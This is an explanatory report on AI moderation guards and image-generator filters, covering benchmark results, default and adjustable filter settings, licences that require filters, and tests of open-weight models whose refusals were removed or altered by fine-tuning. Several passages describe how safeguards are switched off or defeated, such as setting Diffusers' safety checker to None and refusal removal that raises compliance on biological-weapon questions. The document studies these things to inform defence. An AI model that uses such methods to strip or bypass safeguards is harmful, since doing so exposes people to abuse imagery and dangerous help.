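| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.3% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 0.03 |

The smallest Qwen3Guard came within about three points of the largest, so a deployer with little computing power loses little by using it on clear cases like these. The mode matters much more than the size, as the 8B model caught only 82.3% of the harmful prompts in loose mode.

ShieldGemma's result of 18% is so low that it may partly reflect how the test used the model. It caught 58% of prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats but none about privacy or hacking. In the Qwen Team's tests, the larger ShieldGemma models averaged an F1 of about 70% on English prompts, below most of their rivals but much better than the 18% would suggest.

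An average can also hide a weakness that matters to a particular deployer. gpt-oss-safeguard caught about 97% of prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but only 71% of hate speech and 81% of sexual content.

### Harmless text that looks dangerous

False positive rates in everyday use are probably higher than those in *BELLS-O*, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline prompts. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) gives results on PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito". WildGuard wrongly flagged about 23% of them, compared with 0.3% of the harmless prompts in *BELLS-O*.

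Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged only about 5% of the PHTest prompts, and Llama Guard 4 about 7%. Llama Guard 4 flags far fewer harmless questions than WildGuard but misses many more harmful ones. A pest-control company could reasonably choose Llama Guard 4, and a children's homework service could reasonably choose WildGuard.

### Other languages

The Qwen Team tested guards on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in many languages. These are F1 scores from 2025:

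| Guard | English | Chinese | Arabic | Average of 30 less common languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 92.1% | 90.6% | 88.4% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 74.8% | 62.4% | 43.5% | 43.9% |
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9% | 80.6% | 17.3% | 37.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 75.8% | 72.9% | 50.9% | 51.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 47.4% | 46.6% | 46.0% |

WildGuard has the best score in English but is nearly useless in Arabic, so a deployer who tested it only in English would miss this failure. Llama Guard 3 does about equally badly in every language, which suggests that its definition of a violation differs from the benchmark's. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that, on the same benchmark, about 95% of the prompts Llama Guard 3 flagged were toxic, but it found only 29% of the toxic prompts. On another multilingual set, PolyGuard-Prompts, it found 58%.

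Qwen3Guard's score holds up well across languages in strict mode, but in loose mode it is 31 points lower in Arabic than in English. A deployer who chooses loose mode to avoid annoying English speakers may remove much of the protection for speakers of other languages.

OpenAI tested the gpt-oss-safeguard models in 14 languages by having them answer exam questions rather than classify content under a policy, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well they moderate in languages other than English. At the highest reasoning level, the 20b model answered 81.9% of the questions correctly in Spanish and 52.6% in Yoruba. Its moderation is probably also worse in Yoruba than in Spanish.

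### Policies that the model has never seen

A guard that reads policies is only useful if it can apply new ones. In one OpenAI test, models received several policies at once, and an item counted as correct only if the model judged it correctly under all of them. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3% and the 20b version 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI's much larger general model. The two safeguard models did better on two ordinary benchmarks. Both had an F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset and about 79% to 80% on ToxicChat, which consists of real messages to a chatbot.

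*SafePyramid* is harder. Zhang and colleagues wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations, using language models and some human review. The model being tested had to list exactly the rules that the conversation broke. The easiest policies have about 16 independent rules. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The hardest level has about 33 rules and rewrites the policy using invented concepts, so that models can't rely on what they already know about safety.

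| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |

The guard would perform better in most products than these scores suggest. The average conversation broke between five and seven rules, and missing one counted as complete failure, while most deployers only need to know whether to block something. Few real policies use invented concepts, either. But exceptions are common in real policies, and a score of 2% is a strong reason not to give the model a long policy with many exceptions.

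Judging one rule at a time helped a lot, partly because the researchers had already grouped each rule with the exceptions that affected it. A deployer can do the same, but a policy with 29 rules may then need 29 checks per message.

There is also some evidence that a guard can appear to follow a policy while relying on its training. *LPG* (2026) took unsafe examples and deleted only the rules they broke, so the correct answer became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a guard built for custom policies, changed its verdict in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. This matters most to deployers who want to allow something other sites ban. They can test their own guard the same way, by deleting a rule and seeing whether the verdict changes.

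The wording of the instructions also affects accuracy, in ways that are hard to predict. Waibl and colleagues gave four general models three versions of the moderation instructions. GPT-5.2 was right 93.9% of the time with a very short version and 89.8% with a longer one that listed the harms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with the longer version, rising from 74.5% to 84.5%. A policy tuned for one model may therefore need retesting on another.

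### Delay and computation

In *BELLS-O*, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b took 0.51 seconds per prompt, compared with about 0.2 seconds for the best fixed-category guards. *BabelSafe* (2026) found a far larger gap, with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b averaging 13.3 seconds and Llama Guard 3 8B averaging 0.11. Differences in hardware and the amount of reasoning probably explain much of the disagreement. Half a second is fine for a chatbot but 13 seconds is too long, so a deployer has to measure the delay on the system that will run the guard.

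Filtering costs little for most websites. Checking 1,000 prompts one at a time with Qwen3Guard 8B cost Waibl and colleagues about 13 cents, and checking them in batches cost less than half a cent. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which they used through a hosted service, cost about 8 cents per 1,000. For someone running a model on a home computer, the problem is speed. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, current guards need a graphics processor to be fast enough and take on the order of seconds without one.

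Safety reasoning takes a lot of computing at a large scale. OpenAI reports that it used as much as 16% of all computing in some of the company's recent launches. To limit this, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the relevant items to the reasoning model. Sometimes it lets the conversation continue while the reasoning model works, and steps in later if the model finds a problem. This keeps the chatbot fast, but the user may read an unsafe reply before OpenAI steps in.

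Newer guards are designed to apply a written policy without long reasoning. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, describe PolicyLM-1.7B, which joined their collection of open safety models in October 2026. It scores several categories from 0 to 1 in a single pass, and they call it fast enough for live chat. According to Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026), CoPE-B-S1, released later that month, also answers many policy questions in one pass, at roughly the same cost however many there are. If these models are as accurate as their developers suggest, the main practical objection to written policies will mostly disappear. *SafePyramid* and *BELLS-O* did not test either model.

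### Why scores from different benchmarks can't be ranked

A guard with an F1 of 90% on one benchmark may be worse than a guard with 80% on another, partly because the benchmarks define harm differently. Qwen3Guard 8B scores 68.9% on ToxicChat in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode. On Aegis, which has stricter labels, it scores 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode.

The Qwen Team reports an average F1 of 90.0% for the 8B model on seven sets of English prompts, ahead of PolyGuard at 87.0% and WildGuard at 85.8%. But it used whichever mode scored better on each benchmark. With either mode used throughout, the average is about 86%, below PolyGuard's. This is the fairer figure because a deployer can't switch modes to suit each message.

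F1 also depends on how much of the test material is harmful. Imagine a guard that catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones:

| Test set | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful, 1,000 harmless | 900 | 50 | 92% |
| 100 harmful, 1,900 harmless | 90 | 95 | 63% |

The guard has not changed. Harmful messages are rare on most websites, so the lower figure is closer to what a moderator would experience.

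Even a careful benchmark can accidentally favour a particular model. In an early run of *BELLS-O*, a small Mistral model scored a suspiciously high 97%. Waibl and colleagues had used another Mistral model to write some of the test prompts, and suspected that the small one was recognizing that model's style. After they had a different model paraphrase those prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while the other models' scores barely changed.

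### Choosing between fixed categories and a written policy

A fixed-category guard is probably enough for a shop whose chatbot answers questions about coats. Its categories cover most of the usual harms the shop wants to stop, and it responds quickly. Its behaviour is easier to predict because the shop can't accidentally change it by rewording a sentence. Qwen3Guard in strict mode looks like a sensible default, especially if customers write in several languages, provided the shop first tests it on a few hundred real questions to see how many it wrongly blocks.

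The gaming forum needs a written policy, because none of the standard categories covers aimbots. It should keep the policy short, split up rules with many exceptions, and save a set of labelled posts to test the policy on after every edit. If cheating is its main problem and the rules rarely change, it may eventually do better to train its own classifier. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

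A larger site can combine the two, using a fixed-category guard on every post and a written policy for those the guard flags as doubtful. However, posts that the guard passes never reach the policy model. A post about aimbots would probably pass a guard that covers violence and self-harm, so the forum would need another way to select posts for the policy model, such as a list of cheating terms.

Like an outside moderation service, a guard sometimes fails to return a usable answer. In *BELLS-O*, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b returned no verdict for about 9 of the 1,400 prompts. The software that mozilla.ai documents in *gpt-oss-safeguard* blocks the content in such cases. Blocking seems right for a homework service, but the operators of a busy forum might prefer to publish the post and queue it for a moderator.

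## Setting, loosening and switching off a filter

Whether to block or publish when a guard returns no verdict is one of several choices a deployer has to make before a filter goes live. The invented coat studio might make them like this:

| Setting | Options | The studio's choice |
|---|---|---|
| On or off | Run the filter for everyone, for some users or not at all | On for every customer |
| Threshold | Anything from strict to loose | Strict, because coats rarely look like nudity |
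| Categories | Whichever harms the filter can tell apart | Nudity only |
| Policy text | Any written rules, if the filter can read them | None, because its filter can't |
| Action on a match | Block, blur, warn the user, or just log the score | Block the picture, log the score and offer another attempt |
| Action when the filter fails | Block, publish, or ask a person | Block |

Anyone who runs a downloaded model can change every setting in this table. A company that hosts the model can keep control of some settings, and the studio's customers can change only the settings the studio offers on its website.

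The software may limit what a deployer can do with flagged pictures, as Diffusers does by replacing those the Safety Checker flags with black squares. According to Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, the library's version of Safe Latent Diffusion (the steering method) also returns flagged pictures in a separate list, so a deployer's code could blur them or send them to a moderator. This version starts steering after 10 steps by default, as in the medium setting, and a deployer can turn steering off by setting its strength below 1.

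### Defaults in downloaded models

Diffusers runs the Safety Checker with the first versions of Stable Diffusion unless the user leaves it out. Since version 0.5.1 of the library, users have been able to do this by setting `safety_checker` to `None` when they load the model. A post in *Lesson 9 official topic*, a thread on the fast.ai course forum, recommends this option only for experiments and research. The writer asks readers not to use it in anything public and warns that they might be breaching the licence they accepted.

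A user in *Very strict NSFW censor* says that leaving the checker out "brings a warning". The warning doesn't prevent anything, but a deployer who copied the code from a tutorial learns from it that the filter is missing.

Packt's textbook passage *Turning off the model safety checker* presents disabling the checker as a temporary measure for testing. It also wrongly says the checker looks for violent content.

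Later versions of Stable Diffusion stopped running the safety checker by default. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* lists a separate setting, normally on, for whether a model requires the checker. In November 2022 a Hugging Face developer edited the files of Stable Diffusion 2 so that its users wouldn't see the warning (patrickvonplaten, 2022, *Make sure warning is not displayed for safety checker*). Users of version 2.1 have since asked how to turn the checker on, in *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger successor, also runs without the checker in Diffusers, and a reply in *SDXL Safety Checker* gives code for adding it.

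The makers of Stable Diffusion 2 had cleaned its training data, which may explain the change. However, in *Beyond the Safety Tax*, version 2.1 produced more sexual images than version 1.4 with the checker on. A deployer who upgraded and trusted the library's defaults may therefore have made their website less safe.

A missing filter is also easy to overlook in code. If no safety check has run, Diffusers returns None as the result instead of true or false. Python treats None as false in a simple test, so a program that shows every picture not marked unsafe will show all of them.

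Ideogram 4 likewise has no filter until the deployer supplies the Hive keys. A filter that is on by default seems better for careless deployers, because they will notice black squares and look for the cause. Without a filter, they may not notice a problem until a customer complains about a picture.

### Adjustable and fixed filters on hosted services

A company that runs the model on its own computers can enforce a setting. According to Google's *Safety settings*, developers using the Gemini API can adjust five filters, for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. Each has four settings: off, block few, block some and block most. All five are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, because Google considers the models' own behaviour adequate for most uses. Protections against the worst harms always stay on. Google's *Understand and configure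 safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among these harms.

Microsoft chose the opposite default for the models it hosts on its Azure cloud service. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, filters for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm check both prompts and replies, and block anything of medium severity or above. Every customer can choose a low, medium or high threshold for each category, with separate settings for prompts and replies. Customers need Microsoft's approval to switch a filter off or have it label content without blocking it. Only "managed customers" can apply, and Microsoft isn't accepting new ones, so the loosest setting available to a newcomer still blocks high-severity content.

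By default, Microsoft filters image generators at the stricter low threshold. It also checks prompts to these models for public figures, deceptive pictures of political candidates and well-known fictional characters. When it hosts Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models, it filters only text, although the models also accept pictures.

Microsoft's thresholds are confusingly named after the lowest severity they block, so "low" is the strictest setting and "high" is the loosest. Microsoft's overview of its newer guardrails wrongly labels "high" the most restrictive setting, although it says in the same line that "high" flags only the most severe content. A deployer who trusts the label could pick the loosest filter when they want the strictest. The guardrail on an agent (a model that can use tools) completely replaces the one on the underlying model, so a loose agent setting overrides a strict model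 setting.

Google's thresholds can also mislead because the Gemini API blocks content based on how likely it is to be harmful, not how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of harm than "The robot slashed me up", though some people would consider the second more severe.

On Google Cloud, the company's service for businesses, the filters use both probability and severity by default and block content if either reaches the threshold, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*. If a sentence scores low for probability and high for severity, a threshold of high would block it on Google Cloud but not on the Gemini API. Google Cloud's web console, like the Gemini API, uses probability alone, so the same threshold can have different effects within Google Cloud depending on whether the deployer sets it in the console.

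Google Cloud offers two settings that stop a filter from blocking content. "Off" returns no scores, but "block none" returns them so that deployers can apply their own rules. "Block none" isn't available to every customer, but it would suit a deployer who wants to log or review doubtful content. Google Cloud gives "off" as the default for current models, while its instructions for one kind of request still list a medium threshold as the default, so it seems wise to set every threshold explicitly.

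Image services may have a separate setting for showing people. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* describes three options for Imagen, its image generator: no people, adults only, or people of all ages. Imagen 4 allows all ages by default. A shop that sells clothes to adults could choose adults only, which would reduce the risk of sexual images of children. This setting alone wouldn't protect the actress in the earlier example, because "adults only" includes celebrities.

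Hosts generally let customers adjust a filter when the right setting depends on the product. The hosted version of FLUX.1 Kontext, an image editor from Black Forest Labs, has fixed filters for CSAM and NCII and adjustable ones for categories such as gore, according to the model card that NVIDIA reproduces. No legitimate customer needs sexual images of children or fake nudes of people who haven't agreed, but a horror game may need gore. Google gives video game dialogue as a reason to allow more "dangerous" content.

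Another approach is to give developers more control than casual users. Replicate, a company that hosts open-weight image models, keeps a safety checker on for people who generate pictures on its website with SDXL, Flux or fine-tuned versions of either. Developers who use its API can switch the checker off, because it sometimes flags safe pictures, according to Replicate's *Safety checking*. This approach works if those developers add a suitable filter.

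Even a filter that customers can't switch off may not always run. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a request goes through unfiltered if Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, and the only sign is an error message in the results. The coat studio wants to block in such cases, so it would have to write code that checks for this message.

| Model or service | Default | What the deployer can change | What the host controls |
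|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 in Diffusers | Filter on | Everything, including whether it runs | Nothing |
| SDXL in Diffusers | No filter | Can add one | Nothing |
| Ideogram 4 | No filter without Hive keys | Can supply keys or use another filter | Nothing |
| Gemini API | Adjustable filters off | Five categories, four settings each | Protections against core harms |
| Azure OpenAI | On, at medium for text and low for images | Thresholds for four categories | Permission to switch those four off |
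| Replicate | On for SDXL and Flux on its website | Can switch it off through the API | The setting on its website |

### Why people loosen filters

Many complaints are about false positives. *Weird behavior with StableDiffusionSafetyChecker* describes a request for a picture of a toy cat flying a plane, where the Safety Checker flagged one of the results. In response, the user disabled the checker in the library's code, which removed all protection.

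A harmless request can fail even at the loosest filter threshold. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a developer using that threshold got a picture of a dog walking in a sunny park, but the request failed when the prompt included a man in a jogging suit. The error message pointed to the setting for people, which the developer had already set to allow adults. The developer complained that customers will rewrite a prompt "at most once", so a shop could lose sales over such errors.

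The user in *Very strict NSFW censor* kept getting black squares and suspected that a graphics card fault was turning the pictures entirely green, which the checker then flagged. Leaving the checker out got rid of the black squares but, if the user was right, didn't fix the fault.

Refusals may also come from the model itself. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, Mujtaba (April 2026) reported refusals for requests about booking medical appointments, even with the violence and self-harm filters at their loosest. Microsoft's filter returns an error when it blocks a prompt, but Mujtaba received a polite refusal, which probably came from the model. If so, no filter setting would have helped. Similarly, Ideogram 4 often returns a flat grey picture for innocuous plain-language prompts, according to mflux-community, which publishes a version of the model for other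 software. This seems to be built into the model, so leaving out the Hive keys wouldn't fix it.

A deployer should find out what blocked a request before loosening a filter. Google Cloud distinguishes refusals by the model from blocks by a filter. Its filter codes identify the category and usually whether the problem was in the prompt or the generated image. For example, the code for people and faces means that the request's settings don't allow them, so loosening a threshold for harmful content wouldn't help.

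Medical use can justify loosening a filter even when the filter works as intended. Clinical notes describe injuries, sexual anatomy and suicidal thoughts, so a tool that summarizes them for doctors may need looser settings than a chatbot for patients. A hospital that runs both on Azure can use a separate configuration for each. Microsoft also lets an application choose a configuration for each request, unless the request includes an image, in which case Microsoft applies its default filter.

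Researchers need to see unfiltered output, which is a good reason to have an off switch for private tests but not for a public website.

Cost is probably a weaker reason than privacy, since filters usually add little to the bill. Ideogram's *Licensing* presents self-hosting as a way to keep prompts and pictures inside a company's own systems, which conflicts with sending both to Hive. Ideogram accepts a local filter if it is at least as strong as Hive's, so a company could resolve the conflict by running one.

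### How strict the threshold should be

Suppose a website generates 1,000,000 images and 1% of them violate its policy. That makes 10,000 violating images and 990,000 acceptable ones. The site can run its filter at either of two thresholds:

| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Share of violations caught | 90% | 70% |
| Share of acceptable images blocked | 5% | 1% |
| Violations caught | 9,000 | 7,000 |
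| Violations missed | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Acceptable images blocked | 49,500 | 9,900 |
| Share of blocked images that were violations | 15% | 41% |

The loose threshold misses 2,000 more violations but blocks 39,600 fewer acceptable images, or about 20 for each extra violation missed. The strict threshold is therefore better if the site considers one missed violation more than about 20 times as bad as one wrongly blocked image. This seems clearly true for a fake nude of a real person, who may never get it off the internet, while a customer whose image is wrongly blocked can try again. It probably isn't true for a little blood in a cartoon. A site should therefore set a separate threshold for each category if its filter allows it.

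The break-even number also depends on how common violations are. It is the difference in false positive rates times the share of acceptable images, divided by the difference in detection rates times the share of violating images:

(0.04 × 0.99) ÷ (0.20 × 0.01) ≈ 20

If only 0.1% of the images violate the policy, the result is about 200. A site whose customers rarely violate the policy therefore blocks far more acceptable images for each violation it prevents. The coat studio is such a site, but a strict setting may still suit it because a nudity filter should wrongly block far fewer than 5% of coat pictures.

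Human review can reduce the number of images that a strict threshold wrongly blocks. The site could automatically block images that fail the loose threshold and have people check those that fail only the strict one. The reviewers would see 41,600 images, 2,000 of them violations. At ten seconds each, the work would take about 116 hours. If the reviewers made no mistakes, the site would catch 9,000 violations and wrongly block 9,900 images. It would still miss 1,000 violations, because nobody would look at the images that pass both thresholds.

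In practice, deployers rarely know these error rates in advance. Microsoft's guide to its filters gives none for the three thresholds. Microsoft recommends that customers test their own application for possible harms, measure them, and measure them again after adding a filter.

### Licences that require a filter

A licence can require people to use a filter that the software lets them remove. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* allows free non-commercial, non-production use of models such as FLUX.2 [dev], provided that users apply filters or manual review. The company's *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* similarly require companies that pay to run the models themselves to maintain filters against unlawful or infringing content, or to review the output before distributing it.

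The commercial terms leave deployers some freedom to configure the filter. Because the duty concerns unlawful or infringing content, an art website could apparently allow legal nudes and still comply. The duty also sets no maximum error rate, so a weak filter might technically satisfy it. Manual review is a sensible alternative for a small business whose staff already look at every picture. It offers little protection if the reviewer is the person who wanted the fake nude, although Black Forest Labs' terms separately forbid making unlawful content.

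NVIDIA's Community Model License has a clause against disabling a safety guardrail or reducing its "efficacy". The clause also covers a guardrail's "hyperparameters", which probably include its threshold. Someone who loosened the threshold but left the filter running might therefore break this licence, though not the FLUX terms.

Black Forest Labs doesn't require filters for all its open-weight models. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base*, the filter requirement applies to the larger 9B models in the klein family. For the 4B models, released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, the company only encourages deployers to use filters. The 4B card says people may not use the model for several purposes, including NCII. But it says that nothing in the card restricts or modifies the licence, so this list probably isn't binding as a licence term. Laws against such images still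 apply. The exception covers a widely used model. The 4B Base model had about 229,000 downloads in a month, compared with about 223,000 for FLUX.2 [dev].

The developers publish little about enforcement. In Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the company says it may contact known deployers at random to check that they use filters or manual review, and that it continues to send takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models. But it gives no results from any checks, names no recipient of a takedown request, and doesn't say whether any request concerned a missing filter. Ideogram says it may monitor public deployments "from time to time" but can't catch everything, and asks people to report deployments without the required filters. These statements don't show whether any deployer has faced consequences for leaving out a filter.

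Enforcement is easier when the developer knows who has the model. Black Forest Labs makes people share their contact information and accept its terms before they download FLUX.2 [dev] from Hugging Face. Ideogram has a similar gate, but Unsloth, which republishes models, offers an ungated copy of Ideogram's weights. The licence still applies to people who download this copy, even though they didn't have to click to accept it. If they run the model on a public website, Ideogram can test the site with a prompt that a filter should block, but it has no way to test a copy on a private computer.

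## Testing the model with and without its filter

A developer can't test the copies of its model on other people's computers, but it can find out roughly how they will behave by running four tests before release. These should cover the four ways people will use the model, which are with the filter that came with it, with no filter, with a different filter, and with altered weights.

| Test | What the developer runs | What people learn from it |
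|---|---|---|
| Bare model | The released weights with every filter off | What someone gets who downloads only the weights |
| Filtered model | The same weights with the supplied filter at its default setting | What customers get from a deployer who keeps the defaults |
| Filter alone | The filter on labelled items, some violating and some acceptable | How often the filter errs, whichever model made the item |
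| Modified model | The weights after further training or other changes, with every filter off | How much of the bare model's safety survives alteration |

A filtered model's violation rate is a poor guide to how a downloaded copy will behave, because users can leave out the filter. Developers are still most tempted to report this rate, since the filtered model is closest to a finished product and usually has the fewest violations. Suppose testers try 100 times to get a forbidden picture from each of two generators. Generator A produces 60 such pictures, and its filter catches 54. Generator B produces six and has no filter. Both developers can report a violation rate of 6%, but A's rate rises to 60% if somebody leaves out its filter.

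### Designing the tests

People or a different classifier should judge the results, because a filter that scored its own test would always get full marks.

A developer can save the images a model generates without its filter, then run the filter over them to see exactly which ones it blocks. However, users who get a black square instead of an image may reword their request, so testers should also try to get past the filter while it is running.

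The tests need ordinary requests as well as forbidden ones. Ordinary requests show how many acceptable pictures the filter blocks when it is on, and whether modifying the model also ruined it. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a standard set of tests for altered text models, counts an alteration as successful only if the model keeps most of its general ability. A badly damaged model may agree to every harmful request but be unable to help with any of them.

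Developers should also test the exact files they plan to publish. They often round the weights to fewer digits for release than they use in training, which can erase a small change. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tried to remove a text model's ability to write Perl programs. In some runs, the measured drop in this ability was only a seventh to a half as large in the saved copies as during training. A developer who tested only the training version would have overestimated the protection.

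Testing for CSAM is harder because creating it is a crime in many countries, even for testers. Stability AI's *Annual Integrity Transparency Report*, which covers April 2024 to April 2025, describes two approaches. The company prompts its models for adult nudity and sexual activity, and treats their ability to produce it as a warning sign. It also worked with a British police unit to test Stable Diffusion 3 before release, and nobody managed to generate CSAM.

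Stability AI says it tested 100% of its models with the adult prompts and found problems in 0% of them, but it doesn't give the number of models or attempts with these percentages. The number of attempts matters when the result is zero. If all of 100 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. If all of 3,000 attempts fail, the upper limit is about 0.1%.

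### The FLUX.2 evaluation

The card for FLUX.2 [dev] describes Black Forest Labs' outside tests but doesn't give violation rates. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), published on 24 February, gives some figures. Black Forest Labs had an outside firm, Cinder, try to produce NCII and CSAM with five FLUX.2 models and with popular open-weight models from other developers. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts, some with text alone and some with uploaded pictures.

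People labelled the results. Their criteria for potential NCII included whether a picture showed someone undressed who was still identifiable, and for CSAM they followed legal definitions. The FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many violations as the other popular models, including some developed or funded by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Cinder had also tested earlier versions of the FLUX.2 models, and further training reduced their violations by 77% to 98%.

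These figures seem to describe the models without filters, since Black Forest Labs treats filtering as a later step. The company says subsequent tests with Cinder suggested that standard moderation during deployment could remove nearly all the remaining violations.

These tests are much better evidence than a statement that a developer takes safety seriously. Human labelling avoids using a filter to evaluate itself, and running the same evaluation on rival models shows whether a release makes abuse easier than it already was. The small [klein] models had the fewest violations. This result is especially useful because the licence for the 4B versions doesn't require a filter, so many people may run them without one.

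Black Forest Labs commissioned and published the evaluation. It reports each model's violation rate only relative to that of the worst model, Hunyuan Image 3.0, so a deployer can't tell whether a FLUX.2 model fails once in 20 attempts or once in 2,000. Reductions of 77% and 98% also leave very different violation rates. If an early version produced a violating picture in half of all attempts, a 77% reduction would leave a rate of 11.5% and a 98% reduction would leave 1%. The company gives no margins of error and doesn't report results for NCII and CSAM separately.

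The comparison with rivals may also overstate FLUX.2's advantage. Black Forest Labs used Cinder's findings on early versions to decide how to train the later ones, so its models, unlike their rivals, were in effect trained for this kind of test. The tenfold difference could shrink with prompts from testers who had no part in the training, though it seems unlikely to disappear entirely.

The claim about deployment filters doesn't include a number or the name of a filter, so deployers can't assume that the filter supplied with FLUX.2 [dev] removes nearly everything.

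The evaluation also didn't cover fine-tuned models or models with a LoRA added. Black Forest Labs acknowledges this and expects its safeguards to be harder to circumvent than those of other models. That is plausible, because it filtered nude and pornographic pictures out of the training data, and anyone trying to restore the model's ability to generate them would probably need to supply such pictures. But this is still a prediction, and experience with text models is a reason to test it.

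### Text models without their refusals

A text model's main built-in safeguard is usually its training to refuse harmful requests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of those refusals by testing models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families before and after removing them. The tests used no external filter, so they compare each original model with its modified version.

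They asked each model 283 dangerous questions about biological weapons and counted how often it complied. They also measured its knowledge with harmless multiple-choice questions on related biology. Multiplying the compliance rate by the share of correct answers gives a rough estimate of how much dangerous help the model would provide. The table shows some results for the more effective of their two removal methods.

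| Model | Dangerous questions answered | Knowledge questions correct | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2% → 67% | 57% → 56% | 0.01 → 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% → 98% | 73% → 74% | 0.00 → 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% → 99% | 82% → 82% | 0.15 → 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% → 99% | 75% → 74% | 0.32 → 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 21% → 98% | 84% → 84% | 0.18 → 0.82 |

The training taught these models to withhold knowledge but did not remove it. Llama 3.1 8B looked perfectly safe when tested as released, but answered almost everything after the change. The quality of its answers to harmless trivia barely moved, from 93% to 92%. The gap between the released and changed versions was larger for bigger models, because they contain more knowledge.

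Deployers can also remove refusals by accident. When Dombrowski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 examples with only harmless answers, the share of dangerous questions it answered rose from 0% to 86%. A company that fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions might weaken its refusals in the same way without noticing. Developers should therefore test models after ordinary fine-tuning as well as after deliberate abuse.

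The product in the last column is a crude measure. A model that refused nothing and guessed every answer would score about 0.25, because each question has four choices. Models may also be worse at dangerous tasks than at harmless questions on the same subject, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. None of these models had safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, including five that did have such safeguards, against nine kinds of alteration. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. For every model, at least one alteration produced a compliance score above 0.74 while lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. They also note that defences whose inventors report resistance to thousands of training steps have lasted only several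 hundred when others tested them.

### Testing a modified model before release

OpenAI ran this kind of test on gpt-oss before publishing the weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that developers who report only the released version's refusal rate ignore what a determined attacker would do. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and used OpenAI's training methods to make the larger gpt-oss model as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

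The altered model refused almost no requests. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the altered model scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

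In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI reports that its internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field. It also reports that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Most of the cards described earlier include no such findings about a modified model.

OpenAI was still evaluating its own model. Wallace and colleagues also didn't give the rival models the same extra training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. Methods for altering models have improved since the comparison was made in August 2025, and downloaded copies of gpt-oss remain in use.

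Most small developers can't afford to imitate an attacker with millions of dollars, but they can fine-tune the model on one graphics card for a few days and report the results. That would be a sensible test for the coat studio, because the person most likely to abuse its model is someone with a home computer and a photograph of a colleague.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

If the modified model gets a bad result, developers have two main options. They can train a new model on data without the dangerous material, or try to remove the dangerous ability from the existing model, which researchers call unlearning. Filtering the data has worked better so far.

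In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several text models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on all the data and the others on data without documents related to dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed about 8% to 9% of the documents. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one in other subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the safeguard added after training.

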